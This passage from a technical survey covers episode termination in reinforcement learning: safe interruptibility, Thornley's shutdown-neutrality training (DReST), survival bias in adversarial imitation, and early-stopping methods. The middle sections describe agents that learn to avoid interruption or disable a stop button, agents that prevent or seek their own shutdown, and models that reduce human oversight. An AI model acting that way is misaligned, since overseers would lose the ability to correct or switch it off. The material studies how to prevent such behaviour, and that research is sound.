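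TermPG replaces the constant discount factor with $1-\rho_h$, the estimated probability that the episode continues. In the coin example, this probability is about 0.98 with no coins and 0.5 after four. If each probability stayed the same, earning one point per step would be worth about 56 points in the first case and 2 in the second. With a constant discount factor, both cases would have the same value, which wouldn't reflect how much the agent risks by annoying the passenger.

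The researchers tested TermPG in a driving game, Backseat Driver, where the agent earns rewards for overtaking on a five-lane road. In one version, collecting coins carried a hidden cost. For the other, five people marked where they would end a ride because of "continual discomfort". The researchers trained a model on the resulting 512 examples of endings and used it as the passenger. They also tested TermPG in four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games, with invented dislikes such as leaving the paddle at the side of the screen.

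| Task | Ordinary policy gradient | With a fixed penalty for each interruption | TermPG | TermPG without the changing discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Driving, human data | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Space Invaders | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Asterix | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The scores are average rewards over five training runs and exclude any added penalties. On the coin task, TermPG earned about 50% more than the best alternative, although the paper's text describes this as double. The changing discount accounts for much of the gain, most clearly in Breakout. A fourth method gave the policy a memory of the episode but no cost estimates. In principle, it could have inferred the passenger's patience, but it scored only 3.4 on the coin task, so being interrupted evidently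 doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn why.

Adding a penalty to TermPG by subtracting the estimated costs from the reward raised the score on the human data from 8.3 to 11.8, but lowered it in Breakout from 8.2 to 2.3. Training also took 67% longer than with the ordinary policy gradient. The human results depend on how well the trained model represents real passengers, who might also change their standards as they get used to the agent's driving.

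### Learning as though nobody will interrupt again

An agent that can predict interruptions can prevent them by driving better, but it may also learn to disable the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong therefore want the opposite of TermPG, which teaches agents to account for future interruptions. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to act as though no one will interrupt it again, however often people interrupt it during training.

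In their model, an interruption doesn't end the episode. It makes the agent follow a different policy for a while, such as moving away from a cliff, and then returns control. Whether this affects what the agent learns depends on the algorithm. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After an action that earns $r$ and leads to $s'$, the targets are

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

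Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available in the next state, even if an operator then forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so the operator's choices affect its estimates.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible with a two-state example. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second, where it can earn another 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying forever is worth 1.8 and using the second state is worth 2. If an operator forces an action that earns nothing at least half the time the agent is in the second state, going there is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where no one interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns that the second state is worth visiting.

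Sarsa needs only a small change. After an interruption, the modified algorithm, Safe Sarsa, computes its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

The proof for Q-learning makes several assumptions:

- The task has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed.
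- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its random exploration gradually fades.
- The probability that the agent obeys an interruption rises towards 1 but stays below 1 along the way.

The last condition is needed because an operator who always stopped the agent at the same place would prevent it from learning what lies beyond. One schedule that satisfies the proof lets the agent ignore a share $1/\log t$ of interruptions at step $t$, which is still about 7% after a million steps. A faster schedule uses the number of visits to each state and reduces the share to 1% after 10,000 visits. Either would be hard to accept for an emergency stop on a dangerous machine.

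The theorem requires that the agent can always return to any state, so it covers a robot that people temporarily override but not one that they switch off permanently. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic, computable environment but that no computer could run. They leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. These include the policy-gradient methods that now train many language models.

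Q-learning also loses its advantage if the data misrepresent the interruption. The lunar lander also used an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy wouldn't choose, yet it learned to avoid stops when they were logged as terminations. Q-learning would have the same problem, because its target after a termination is only $r$. The theorem holds because the operator changes the agent's action without changing what the data show about the task.

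### Agents with no preference about when they stop

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone permanently switches them off. Under its assumptions, such an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it expects to achieve more by staying on, and will try to cause shutdown if it expects to do better when off. The assumptions include transitive preferences (if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and planning backwards from the last decision. Philosophers have disputed both, so the theorem doesn't show that every capable agent must care about shutdown.

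In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to train agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. In a short run, such an agent should prefer four coins to two, but it shouldn't prefer a long run with four coins to a short run with two. Ordinary indifference wouldn't be enough, because an indifferent agent would prefer the long run if one coin were added to it. The paper counts an agent as lacking a preference if it chooses between the options at random.

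Their reward function, called DReST, pays less for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. The agent plays a series of short episodes in what looks like the same grid, where it collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. In episode $i$ of the series, a coin worth $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the number of earlier episodes with the same length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the most the agent could collect at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ means an agent that collects everything available earns the same basic reward in a short episode as in a long one. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent chose the short one in its first two episodes. In the third, collecting everything available earns 0.9 if the episode is short and 1.11 if it is long.

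Over 32 episodes, an agent that always collected everything would earn a total reward of about 15.9 if it chose the same length every time and 32.7 on average if it chose at random. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, 32.9, so the trainer has to prevent the agent from remembering its earlier choices. Thornley and colleagues prove that, without that memory, every optimal policy chooses each length with equal probability and then collects as much as possible.

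DReST also removes the usual reason for strategic quitting in these grids, because a run no longer scores better or worse just for being short. But the agent still ends early about half the time, so the method wouldn't suit a designer who only wants the agent to finish its task.

### Tests on new grids and language models

In the 2024 experiments, each simple agent learned a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new grids. They trained neural-network agents on 976 grids with two algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with designs the agents had not seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of similar grids and tested it on 1,000 more with larger coin values.

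Usefulness is the share of available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is, from 0 if it always makes the same choice to 1 if it splits evenly between two lengths.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
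| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

An agent that chose one length 79% of the time in every grid would score a neutrality of 0.75. The PPO and A2C agents trained with DReST also collected a larger share of the available coins on the new grids than agents trained with the ordinary reward, although the latter did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices reduced overfitting, meaning that the agents relied less on details of the training grids.

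The language models also faced 100 scenarios in which they could influence a human overseer. One option offered a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, while the other kept the oversight and offered more reward for any given length. The model trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer in 91% of cases, and the DReST model in 47%.

This is a large drop, but 47% is close to what random choice would produce, and the theory predicts a larger drop. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, an agent without preferences between lengths will act as though it can't affect its chances of shutdown. Such an agent should always choose the option with more reward for any given length, so it should never influence the overseer in these scenarios. The result may therefore show only that the model carried over its tendency to choose at random.

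A later forum summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports extending the fine-tuning to two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These models are still small, and grids with coins are far simpler than settings where an agent might be able to resist shutdown in practice.

### Objections to training for neutrality

The agent delays its shutdown half the time only when it knows exactly how long each option will last, so this behaviour need not make it hard to switch off in the real world. There, its actions only change how likely shutdown is, and the theory predicts that it won't give up any reward to make shutdown more or less likely. Cullen and colleagues haven't tested whether agents trained with DReST behave this way, and they list it as future work. The overseer test provides the closest existing evidence, and its result falls well short of the prediction.

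Critics can also question the definition of usefulness. The DReST language model scored a perfect 1.00 for usefulness, yet in 564 of the 1,000 test cases it chose the short run and collected the less valuable coin. The model trained with the ordinary reward always took the more valuable one. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of usefulness. They cite Thornley's argument that agents that treat their shutdown chances as fixed could still be useful in the everyday sense, but this too remains untested.

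DReST could also slow training, because it repeats each grid 32 times, leaving less time for different ones. This didn't happen in the grid experiments. Within 10 million steps, the DReST agents did better on new grids than the agents with the ordinary reward. The language model, however, took considerably longer than its counterpart to reach full usefulness. The reward also requires an estimate of $m$, the most an agent could collect at each length, which is hard to compute in a large task. Cullen and colleagues say a rough approximation is enough to make the choice of length substantially random.

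Neutrality is meant to keep an agent from resisting shutdown even if its other goals are wrong. But if neutrality is as hard to instil reliably as good goals, it adds little protection. Thornley replies that neutrality should be easier to train because it is simple and a trainer can easily observe how long a run lasted, whereas judging whether an agent has good goals is much harder. That makes the reward more accurate, but the behaviour may still not last in unfamiliar situations. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare how well neutrality and other trained properties carry over to such situations.

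## How does the end of an episode leak information about the task?

In CartPole, a standard test task, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top, and the episode ends when the pole falls. If the agent receives one point for every step, it learns to balance the pole, because that is the only way to make the episode last. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so a reward of −1 per step is enough to make climbing the best policy. In both tasks, the reward is the same at every step, and the designer put the information about the pole or the hill into the rule for ending the episode.

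This makes it hard to test algorithms meant to learn a task from demonstrations or human feedback. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library of such algorithms, in both tasks an algorithm needs to learn only "a single bit", the sign of the reward. An algorithm that happens to favour long episodes could balance the pole without learning anything from its demonstrations.

### Rewards from a discriminator

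The problem is best known from *adversarial imitation learning*, in which an agent learns to copy an expert without being told the task's reward. The original method, GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), trains the agent against a second model, the *discriminator*. For each step, consisting of a state and an action, the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that the step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward that rises with $D$. If the agent copies the expert perfectly, the discriminator cannot distinguish the two, and $D$ is 0.5 everywhere.

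Researchers have used several formulas to turn $D$ into a reward:

| $D$ | Positive: $-\log(1-D)$ | Negative: $\log D$ | Neutral: $\log D-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rise with $D$, so they give the highest rewards to the same single steps, those that look most like the expert's. But because $D$ lies between 0 and 1, the first formula never gives a negative reward and the second never gives a positive one. The reward after an episode ends is usually zero, so the choice of formula can decide whether the agent prefers long or short episodes. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) still gives the first formula as GAIL's reward.

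Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show how the positive formula makes an agent linger. An expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. The agent instead goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and only then to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives $D$ = 1/2 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for moving to the goal and 0 for moving back, which the expert never does. The rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0 (using natural logarithms), so with γ = 0.99 the two routes return

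$$\text{expert: } 0.69 + 0.99\times 1.10 = 1.78, \qquad \text{loop: } 0.69 + 0 + 0.98\times 0.69 + 0.97\times 1.10 = 2.44.$$

The agent earns more reward by looping than by copying the expert, and retraining the discriminator hardly helps. By the same calculation, an agent that loops $n$ times before finishing gets a reward of $\log(n+2)$ for the final move. After 100 loops, this reward is only 4.6, while looping forever from state 2 is worth about 34.

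The negative formula makes an agent end the episode early. Suppose the expert is a robot that walks indefinitely. An agent that copies it perfectly loses 0.69 points on every step, or about 69 points in total with γ = 0.99. If the agent throws itself to the floor instead, the discriminator may assign a 99% probability that the action is not the expert's, but the episode ends and the agent loses only 4.6 points, which is less than it would lose in seven steps of perfect walking.

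### Good scores without demonstrations

These biases can be strong enough to produce a good score on their own. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with one that always returned 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it did. Without seeing any demonstrations, the agent earned about 1,000 points per episode on Hopper, the one-legged robot, which was roughly a third of the expert's score. *Behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy directly on the expert's actions, scored lower.

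Even many demonstrations may not help when the bias works against the task. In two further tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. With the positive reward, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. Testing only on Hopper would have overstated how much the algorithm learns from its demonstrations.

### Learning what an ending is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy, called DAC, replaces the zero reward in the absorbing state with a learned one. They extend every finished episode, both the expert's and the agent's, with steps in the absorbing state, which they mark with an extra number in the state description. The discriminator judges these steps like any others. The last step $T$ of an episode is then worth

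$$r(s_T,a_T) + \sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-T}\, r(s_{\text{abs}}),$$

where $r(s_{\text{abs}})$ is the learned reward for being in the absorbing state. If the expert finishes sooner than the agent, absorbing steps are more common in the expert's data, so the discriminator gives them a high $D$ and ending pays well. If only the agent falls, they appear only in the agent's data and get a low $D$. In the walking example, an absorbing reward of −4.6 on every step would make falling cost about 460 points instead of 4.6, so walking would be the better choice.

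DAC quickly learned the robot-arm tasks on which the positive reward had failed. If the absorbing reward is constant, the sum of these rewards has a simple formula, but training was much less stable with this formula than when the algorithm learned the value step by step.

A weakness of this remedy is that all endings lead to the same absorbing state, so the agent receives the same reward there even if one ending is success and another is failure. The discriminator can still distinguish the endings by the final action, but the reward for that action may be tiny compared with the sum of the absorbing-state rewards that follow.

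### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tested this weakness in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* and proposed the neutral formula as an alternative. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives $R$ for an expert action and $-R$ for any other. An agent that loops then loses as much on each wrong move as it gains on each right one, and an agent that quits early misses the positive rewards ahead. With the positive formula and the same discriminator, wrong moves would earn 0 instead of $-R$, and looping would earn more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62.

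They used five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only at the goal, apart from the time limit. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, which ends the episode either way. In DistShift, the agent must cross a room to a goal without touching lava, which also ends the episode. The table gives the share of successful episodes:

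| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, $D$ fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agents trained with the positive reward ran until the time limit in all five tasks. With the negative reward, an agent that had seen no demonstrations solved the Empty task every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing points. In GoToDoor, agents trained with the negative reward had shorter episodes than those trained with the neutral one but succeeded less often, because some of them left through the wrong door. Comparing episode length alone would have wrongly ranked the negative reward above the neutral one.

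The difference of four percentage points in GoToDoor is only two or three episodes, because each result comes from three trained agents with 20 test episodes each. The gaps in RedBlueDoors and DistShift are larger and in the same direction. DAC's 26% in GoToDoor is close to what an agent would get by picking one of the four doors at random, which fits the explanation that DAC can't tell the endings apart. But Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of DAC with a different learning algorithm, so its low scores may not apply to the original.

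### When neutral rewards turn negative

In these five tasks, a successful episode always ends early. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated robot tasks, most of which require the robot to stay upright. The table shows results for the three formulas above, using agents trained with PPO on five demonstrations. Values near 1 mean the agent imitated the expert successfully.

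| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Negative | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The choice of formula made almost no difference in HalfCheetah and Reacher, where every episode has the same length. It mattered in the four tasks where a robot can end the episode by falling. This is good evidence that the formulas differ mainly in what an agent learns from them about ending an episode.

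Kostrikov and colleagues had already described why a neutral reward might fail. At the start of training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so $D$ is low and nearly every reward is negative. The agent then learns to end the episode before it learns to imitate. In Jena and colleagues' grids, this at least drives the agent towards the exits, one of which is the goal, but a walking robot ends the episode by falling over. The learning algorithm also matters, because the neutral reward worked very well on BipedalWalker when Wang used TD3 instead of PPO.

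Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than thought, since the positive reward did well on all six tasks. But none of these tasks rewards the agent for ending an episode early, so they were unlikely to reveal the bias. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) presents a strong new reward function found by automated search. Because its values lie between 0 and 1, it too could make an agent linger in a task that it should finish quickly.

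The same problem with the neutral reward has since appeared in driving simulation. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) train simulated drivers to copy human traffic, and an episode ends if the driver collides or leaves the road. The discriminator usually recognises the simulated drivers, so their average reward is negative and they often learn to end the episode as fast as possible. Earlier work added 5 to every reward to prevent this.

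A fixed addition works only for some discriminators. If $D$ is typically 0.1, the neutral reward is −2.2 and adding 5 makes it 2.8. A better discriminator that typically gives 0.005 produces −5.3, and adding 5 leaves it at −0.3, so crashing pays again. Improving the discriminator can therefore make the drivers less safe. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead recompute the addition in every round $n$ of training:

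$$c(n) = r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{mean}}(n).$$

This holds the average reward at a chosen target. It resembles the reward centering that Naik and colleagues use in continuing tasks, except that the target need not be zero. The designer still has to choose the target, so part of the drivers' incentive to stay on the road comes from the designer rather than from the human data.

### A test with three states

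*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of simple diagnostic tasks, isolates the effect of an episode's ending, which most tasks mix with many other difficulties. It does this with a pair of tasks called EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. In both, the agent starts in one state and always moves to a second, from which it can either go back or move to a terminal state. An episode lasts at most ten steps. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep moving back and forth, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode at the first opportunity. An algorithm with a fixed preference for long or short episodes will pass one test and fail the other.

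The researchers ran three implementations of GAIL, with 15 training runs each and demonstrations from an optimal expert. The versions from the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third version, by Justin Fu, did the reverse. A comparison on one ordinary task could therefore have made either kind look better, even though all three were called GAIL and used the same kind of demonstrations.

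An algorithm that learns from preferences was erratic on both tests, scoring like the expert in some runs and like random play in others. It shows a judge two clips of the agent's behaviour, asks which is better and fits a reward to the answers. With estimated rewards $\hat r$, it predicts that the judge will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$\frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}+e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}}.$$

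If both clips have $k$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies the numerator and denominator of the predicted preference probability by $e^{kc}$, so the prediction doesn't change. Comparisons of equally long clips therefore can't identify the constant, even though it can determine whether an agent should end its episodes. In the EarlyTerm tasks, every clip has the same total reward, so the answers contain no information. The learned reward keeps its random starting value, which favours the right behaviour only by chance.

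### Why removing the bias doesn't stop the leak

DAC lets an algorithm learn whether ending an episode is good or bad. But according to the documentation for the imitation library, correcting the bias only lets different algorithms exploit the end of the episode equally well. An unbiased algorithm could still solve CartPole by inferring from the demonstrations that episodes should be long, without learning how the expert balances the pole.

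The documentation therefore recommends testing with fixed-length episodes. In the pole-balancing task, this means the simulation keeps running until the usual step limit even after the pole falls. If an algorithm has learned only the sign of the reward, every policy then gets the same return, so balancing the pole earns its agent nothing extra. Fixed lengths also make the undetermined constant in preference learning harmless.

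By default, the library doesn't allow GAIL and similar algorithms to train on episodes of varying length. It makes no such check for behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps and can't exploit the ending. This restriction can slow learning, because ending hopeless episodes early usually speeds it up. According to the documentation, varying lengths are acceptable when the ending reveals little about a hard task. For example, if a robot hand has to solve a Rubik's cube, knowing that it shouldn't fall over doesn't tell it how to turn the faces. Even then, researchers should disclose the leak.

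Recent robotics work still uses informative endings. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, improve a large pretrained robot policy with a reward learned from demonstrations and report success rates of at least 90% on five of six simulated tasks. In these tasks, the simulator's success check moves the robot into the absorbing state, so the robot gets information that isn't in the learned reward. The methods they compare against also use successful endings in training, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But the success rates may be harder to reproduce where no reliable check exists.

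### Human feedback with hidden endings

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues hid the ends of episodes so that human feedback would be the agents' only guidance. People compared clips of one or two seconds, and the agents learned from a reward fitted to those choices. In the robot tasks, the researchers removed the rule that ended an episode when a robot fell and added a penalty to the task's true reward instead. The agents couldn't see that reward, so they had to learn about the penalty through the comparisons. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agents received no signal that a life or an episode had ended.

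With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks, strong evidence that they didn't need the endings there. The Atari results were more mixed. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, agents trained on simulated comparisons scored about 20 points, or 50 with enough comparisons, and never matched ordinary reinforcement learning.

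Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that rewarding an agent with one point for every step it stays alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout. If Christiano and colleagues had left the end-of-episode signal in, their Breakout result might have looked like a success for human feedback even if the reward predictor had learned only to give positive numbers.

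### Curious agents that avoid dying

Burda and colleagues removed the end signal for the same reason. Their agents are rewarded for curiosity instead of the game's points. Each agent has a model that predicts what will happen next, and its reward is the prediction error, so the reward is higher in situations that it can't yet predict. Because this error is never negative, an end signal would give the agent a reason to stay alive even if its curiosity were useless, and a good score would be weak evidence that curiosity had helped.

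Without the end-of-episode signal, the learning algorithm treats death as an ordinary move back to the start of the game and keeps counting the rewards that follow. Curiosity-driven agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the opening many times and could predict it well, so returning there gave them little reward. For example, if familiar scenes give 0.1 per step, new ones give 1, and the agent needs 50 steps to get from the start back to where it died, then dying reduces its total curiosity reward by 45 points, without discounting. In Breakout, losing the last life also restores the original wall of bricks, which is much more predictable than a half-destroyed one.

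Agents trained only on curiosity outscored random play in about 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the model represented the screen. These agents did worse than random play in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where finding new situations doesn't reliably earn points. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game's software malfunctioned.

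Hiding the signal doesn't remove everything an ending reveals, because the game's designers decided what counts as dying and where the player restarts, and those decisions still affect a curious agent. Hiding endings can also make learning harder for some algorithms, as Luo's experiment with Catch showed.

### Using the leak on purpose

If the aim is a working robot rather than a fair test of what an algorithm can learn, there is no reason to discard the information in how an episode ends. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) uses this information to train robots to reach goals safely. Its method builds on an algorithm that learns which future states are likely to follow each action. When a failure ends an episode, the states that would have followed are missing from the data, and the original algorithm compares only the futures that remain in the data.

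Suppose one route never fails and 30% of its futures reach the goal. A second route fails half the time, and 40% of its surviving futures reach the goal. The second route looks better if only surviving futures are counted, but only 20% of all its futures reach the goal. *Arrive and Survive* corrects this by also estimating how much of the future survives. It uses that estimate to weight what the algorithm learns about each action, and adds the estimate's logarithm to the score the policy uses to choose actions. In the example, $\log 0.4 + \log 0.5 = \log 0.2$, which matches the second route's true success rate of 20%.

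In simulated navigation and walking tasks, the correction improved both survival and success at reaching goals. Its only safety information was whether an episode had ended in failure. The method handles time limits less well, because its survival estimator counts a robot as having survived if the recording stops before any failure appears, even if the robot was about to fall.

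## When does it pay to cut a failing episode short?

Suppose a simulated character is learning a backflip in episodes of 300 steps. Early in training it falls after about 15 steps and spends the rest of the episode on the floor, so about 95% of its experience comes from lying there. If the trainer ends each episode at the fall, the same 300 steps contain about 20 attempts at the jump.

In training, ending a failing episode early mostly gives up experience, so it is worthwhile when the agent would learn more from a fresh attempt than from continuing. Once the agent is in use, the episode might still have succeeded, so ending it early makes sense only if the computation saved is worth more than the successes lost.

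### Ending on a fall

*DeepMimic* (2018), a method for training simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ends an episode when a body part such as the torso or head touches the ground. Without this rule, the network could train mostly on fallen characters and use much of its capacity on states from which they rarely recover. The paper compares this problem to class imbalance in supervised learning, where a model sees so many examples of one kind that it learns little about the rest.

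The rule also discourages falling, since every step before a fall earns the character between 0 and 1 point. (With step costs, the same rule gave Hämäläinen and colleagues' pendulum a false optimum.)

*DeepMimic* reports that characters often failed to learn difficult kicks, spins and flips when every episode had a fixed length and began in the same pose. The method therefore ends an episode when the character falls, and starts each one at a random point in the recorded movement so that the character can practise landing a backflip before it has learned to jump. Without that practice, jumping would only lower its return, because each jump would end in a bad landing.

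The drawback is that the character never learns what to do on the floor. Its policy still produces actions there, but training has not made them useful. This matters little in an animation, but it is a serious problem for a robot working alone.

A rule that ends episodes too readily can keep an agent from learning to recover from mistakes. Suppose a walking robot stumbles once every 1,000 steps and could learn to catch itself nine times out of ten. If the trainer ends the episode at every stumble, the robot never practises catching itself. In use it may fall every 1,000 steps instead of every 10,000. The trainer can provide that practice by starting some episodes mid-stumble or on the floor and letting them continue.

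### Stopping before the damage is done

On a real robot, a failed episode can also take up a person's time, because someone has to put everything back. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies to reduce this work. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy returns the robot to its starting position.

Before the robot takes an action, the software checks the reset policy's estimated value for it, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$. If the value is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the reset policy takes over instead. If the reset policy earns 1 for returning to the start and 0 otherwise, this value is the estimated probability of returning. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot takes an action only if the estimated chance of returning afterward is at least 40%.

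In a small grid with inescapable cells, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to learn the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck learned somewhat more slowly than with ordinary training, but reached the same reward with half the manual resets. A simulated cheetah running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended up with a much higher reward, probably because it wasted less time at the bottom. Lowering the threshold led to more manual resets in both the arm and cheetah tasks, so the early aborts seem to have prevented some of them.

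The reset policy also gets practice at recovery, since it starts from wherever the forward policy stopped. Without such varied starting points, an agent may not learn the whole task. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent with no resets of any kind had to swing a ball into a cup. After catching the ball, it kept the ball in the cup and collected the maximum reward, so it never learned to catch a ball hanging below the cup. The agent with two policies took the ball out after each attempt and learned the catch.

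The threshold works well only if the reset policy's estimates are accurate, and they may be wrong in places it has never visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several estimators. The robot can abort if any estimator gives a low value, which should prevent more accidents, or only if all do, which leaves more room to explore. Either way, the method requires that the robot can undo at least one of the best outcomes. It would fail on a task such as cracking an egg, because the robot can't undo the crack and so would abort every attempt just before succeeding.

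### LEAST: stopping when the episode is poor and familiar

An episode can be a waste of time without any accident. In a maze with long dead ends, an agent may enter the same branch hundreds of times and walk to the end of it each time. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Courage to Stop*, describe a rule called LEAST ("learn to stop") for ending such episodes during training. It works as follows:

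1. The algorithm keeps a table of value estimates from recent episodes, with a row for each episode and a column for each time step.
2. At step $i$, it takes the median of that step's column as a reference, $\epsilon_i$. Each step needs its own reference because values early and late in an episode can differ greatly.
3. A second table records the size of the *gradient* at each step, meaning how strongly the experience would change the network's value estimates. A large gradient suggests that the agent still has something to learn there. Dividing the column's median by the current gradient gives a weight, $\omega_i$.
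4. The episode ends if the current value estimate $\hat Q_i$ is too low:

$$\hat Q_i < \omega_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\text{median gradient at step } i}{\text{current gradient}}.$$

Suppose the median value at step 200 is 50 and the agent's current estimate is 40. If the current gradient is twice the median, $\omega_i$ is 0.5 and the threshold falls to 25, so the agent continues into unfamiliar territory. If the gradient is only 80% of the median, $\omega_i$ is 1.25, the threshold rises to 62.5 and the episode ends. An estimate of 55 would also end it, even though 55 is better than the median. When the reference is negative, the algorithm divides by $\omega_i$ instead, so that unfamiliarity still makes it more lenient. (In the published pseudocode, the second table holds the error of the value estimate in place of the gradient. The two tend to rise and fall together.)

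A stopped episode has no values for its later steps, so the algorithm fills them in with the lowest values recorded for those steps. Otherwise, the median would rise simply because weak episodes no longer get that far. If many recent episodes have stopped early, the algorithm also adds more random variation to the agent's actions, since an unchanged policy would probably fail in the same way again.

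When LEAST stops an episode early, the replay buffer keeps every step up to that point. In the maze, stopping early reduced the share of stored steps with low value and small errors, from which the agent learns little. The share with low value and large errors hardly changed. The algorithm as written does not store a marker for the end of an episode, so LEAST treats its own stops as truncations and gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid them.

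Liu and colleagues added LEAST to three algorithms (TD3, SAC and REDQ) on four robot tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, with five training runs for each. All three learned faster on average and reached higher final scores, with particularly clear gains for TD3 and SAC on Ant and Walker2d. TD3 learned HalfCheetah more slowly at first but finished higher. LEAST also improved the DrQv2 algorithm on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the agent sees only camera images. On the task of turning an object with a finger, training converged about 30% sooner.

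The MuJoCo tasks were chosen because TD3 and SAC do poorly on them, so the gains may be smaller where an ordinary agent rarely gets stuck. LEAST also made scores more variable, and it needs enough history to work well. On Ant, it scored about 4,700 when its table started with 50 episodes and about 6,800 when it started with 250. Stopping early can also prevent the algorithm from correcting a value estimate that is too low, for example in a long corridor where the agent has never reached the reward at the end.

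### Training on the first 40 steps

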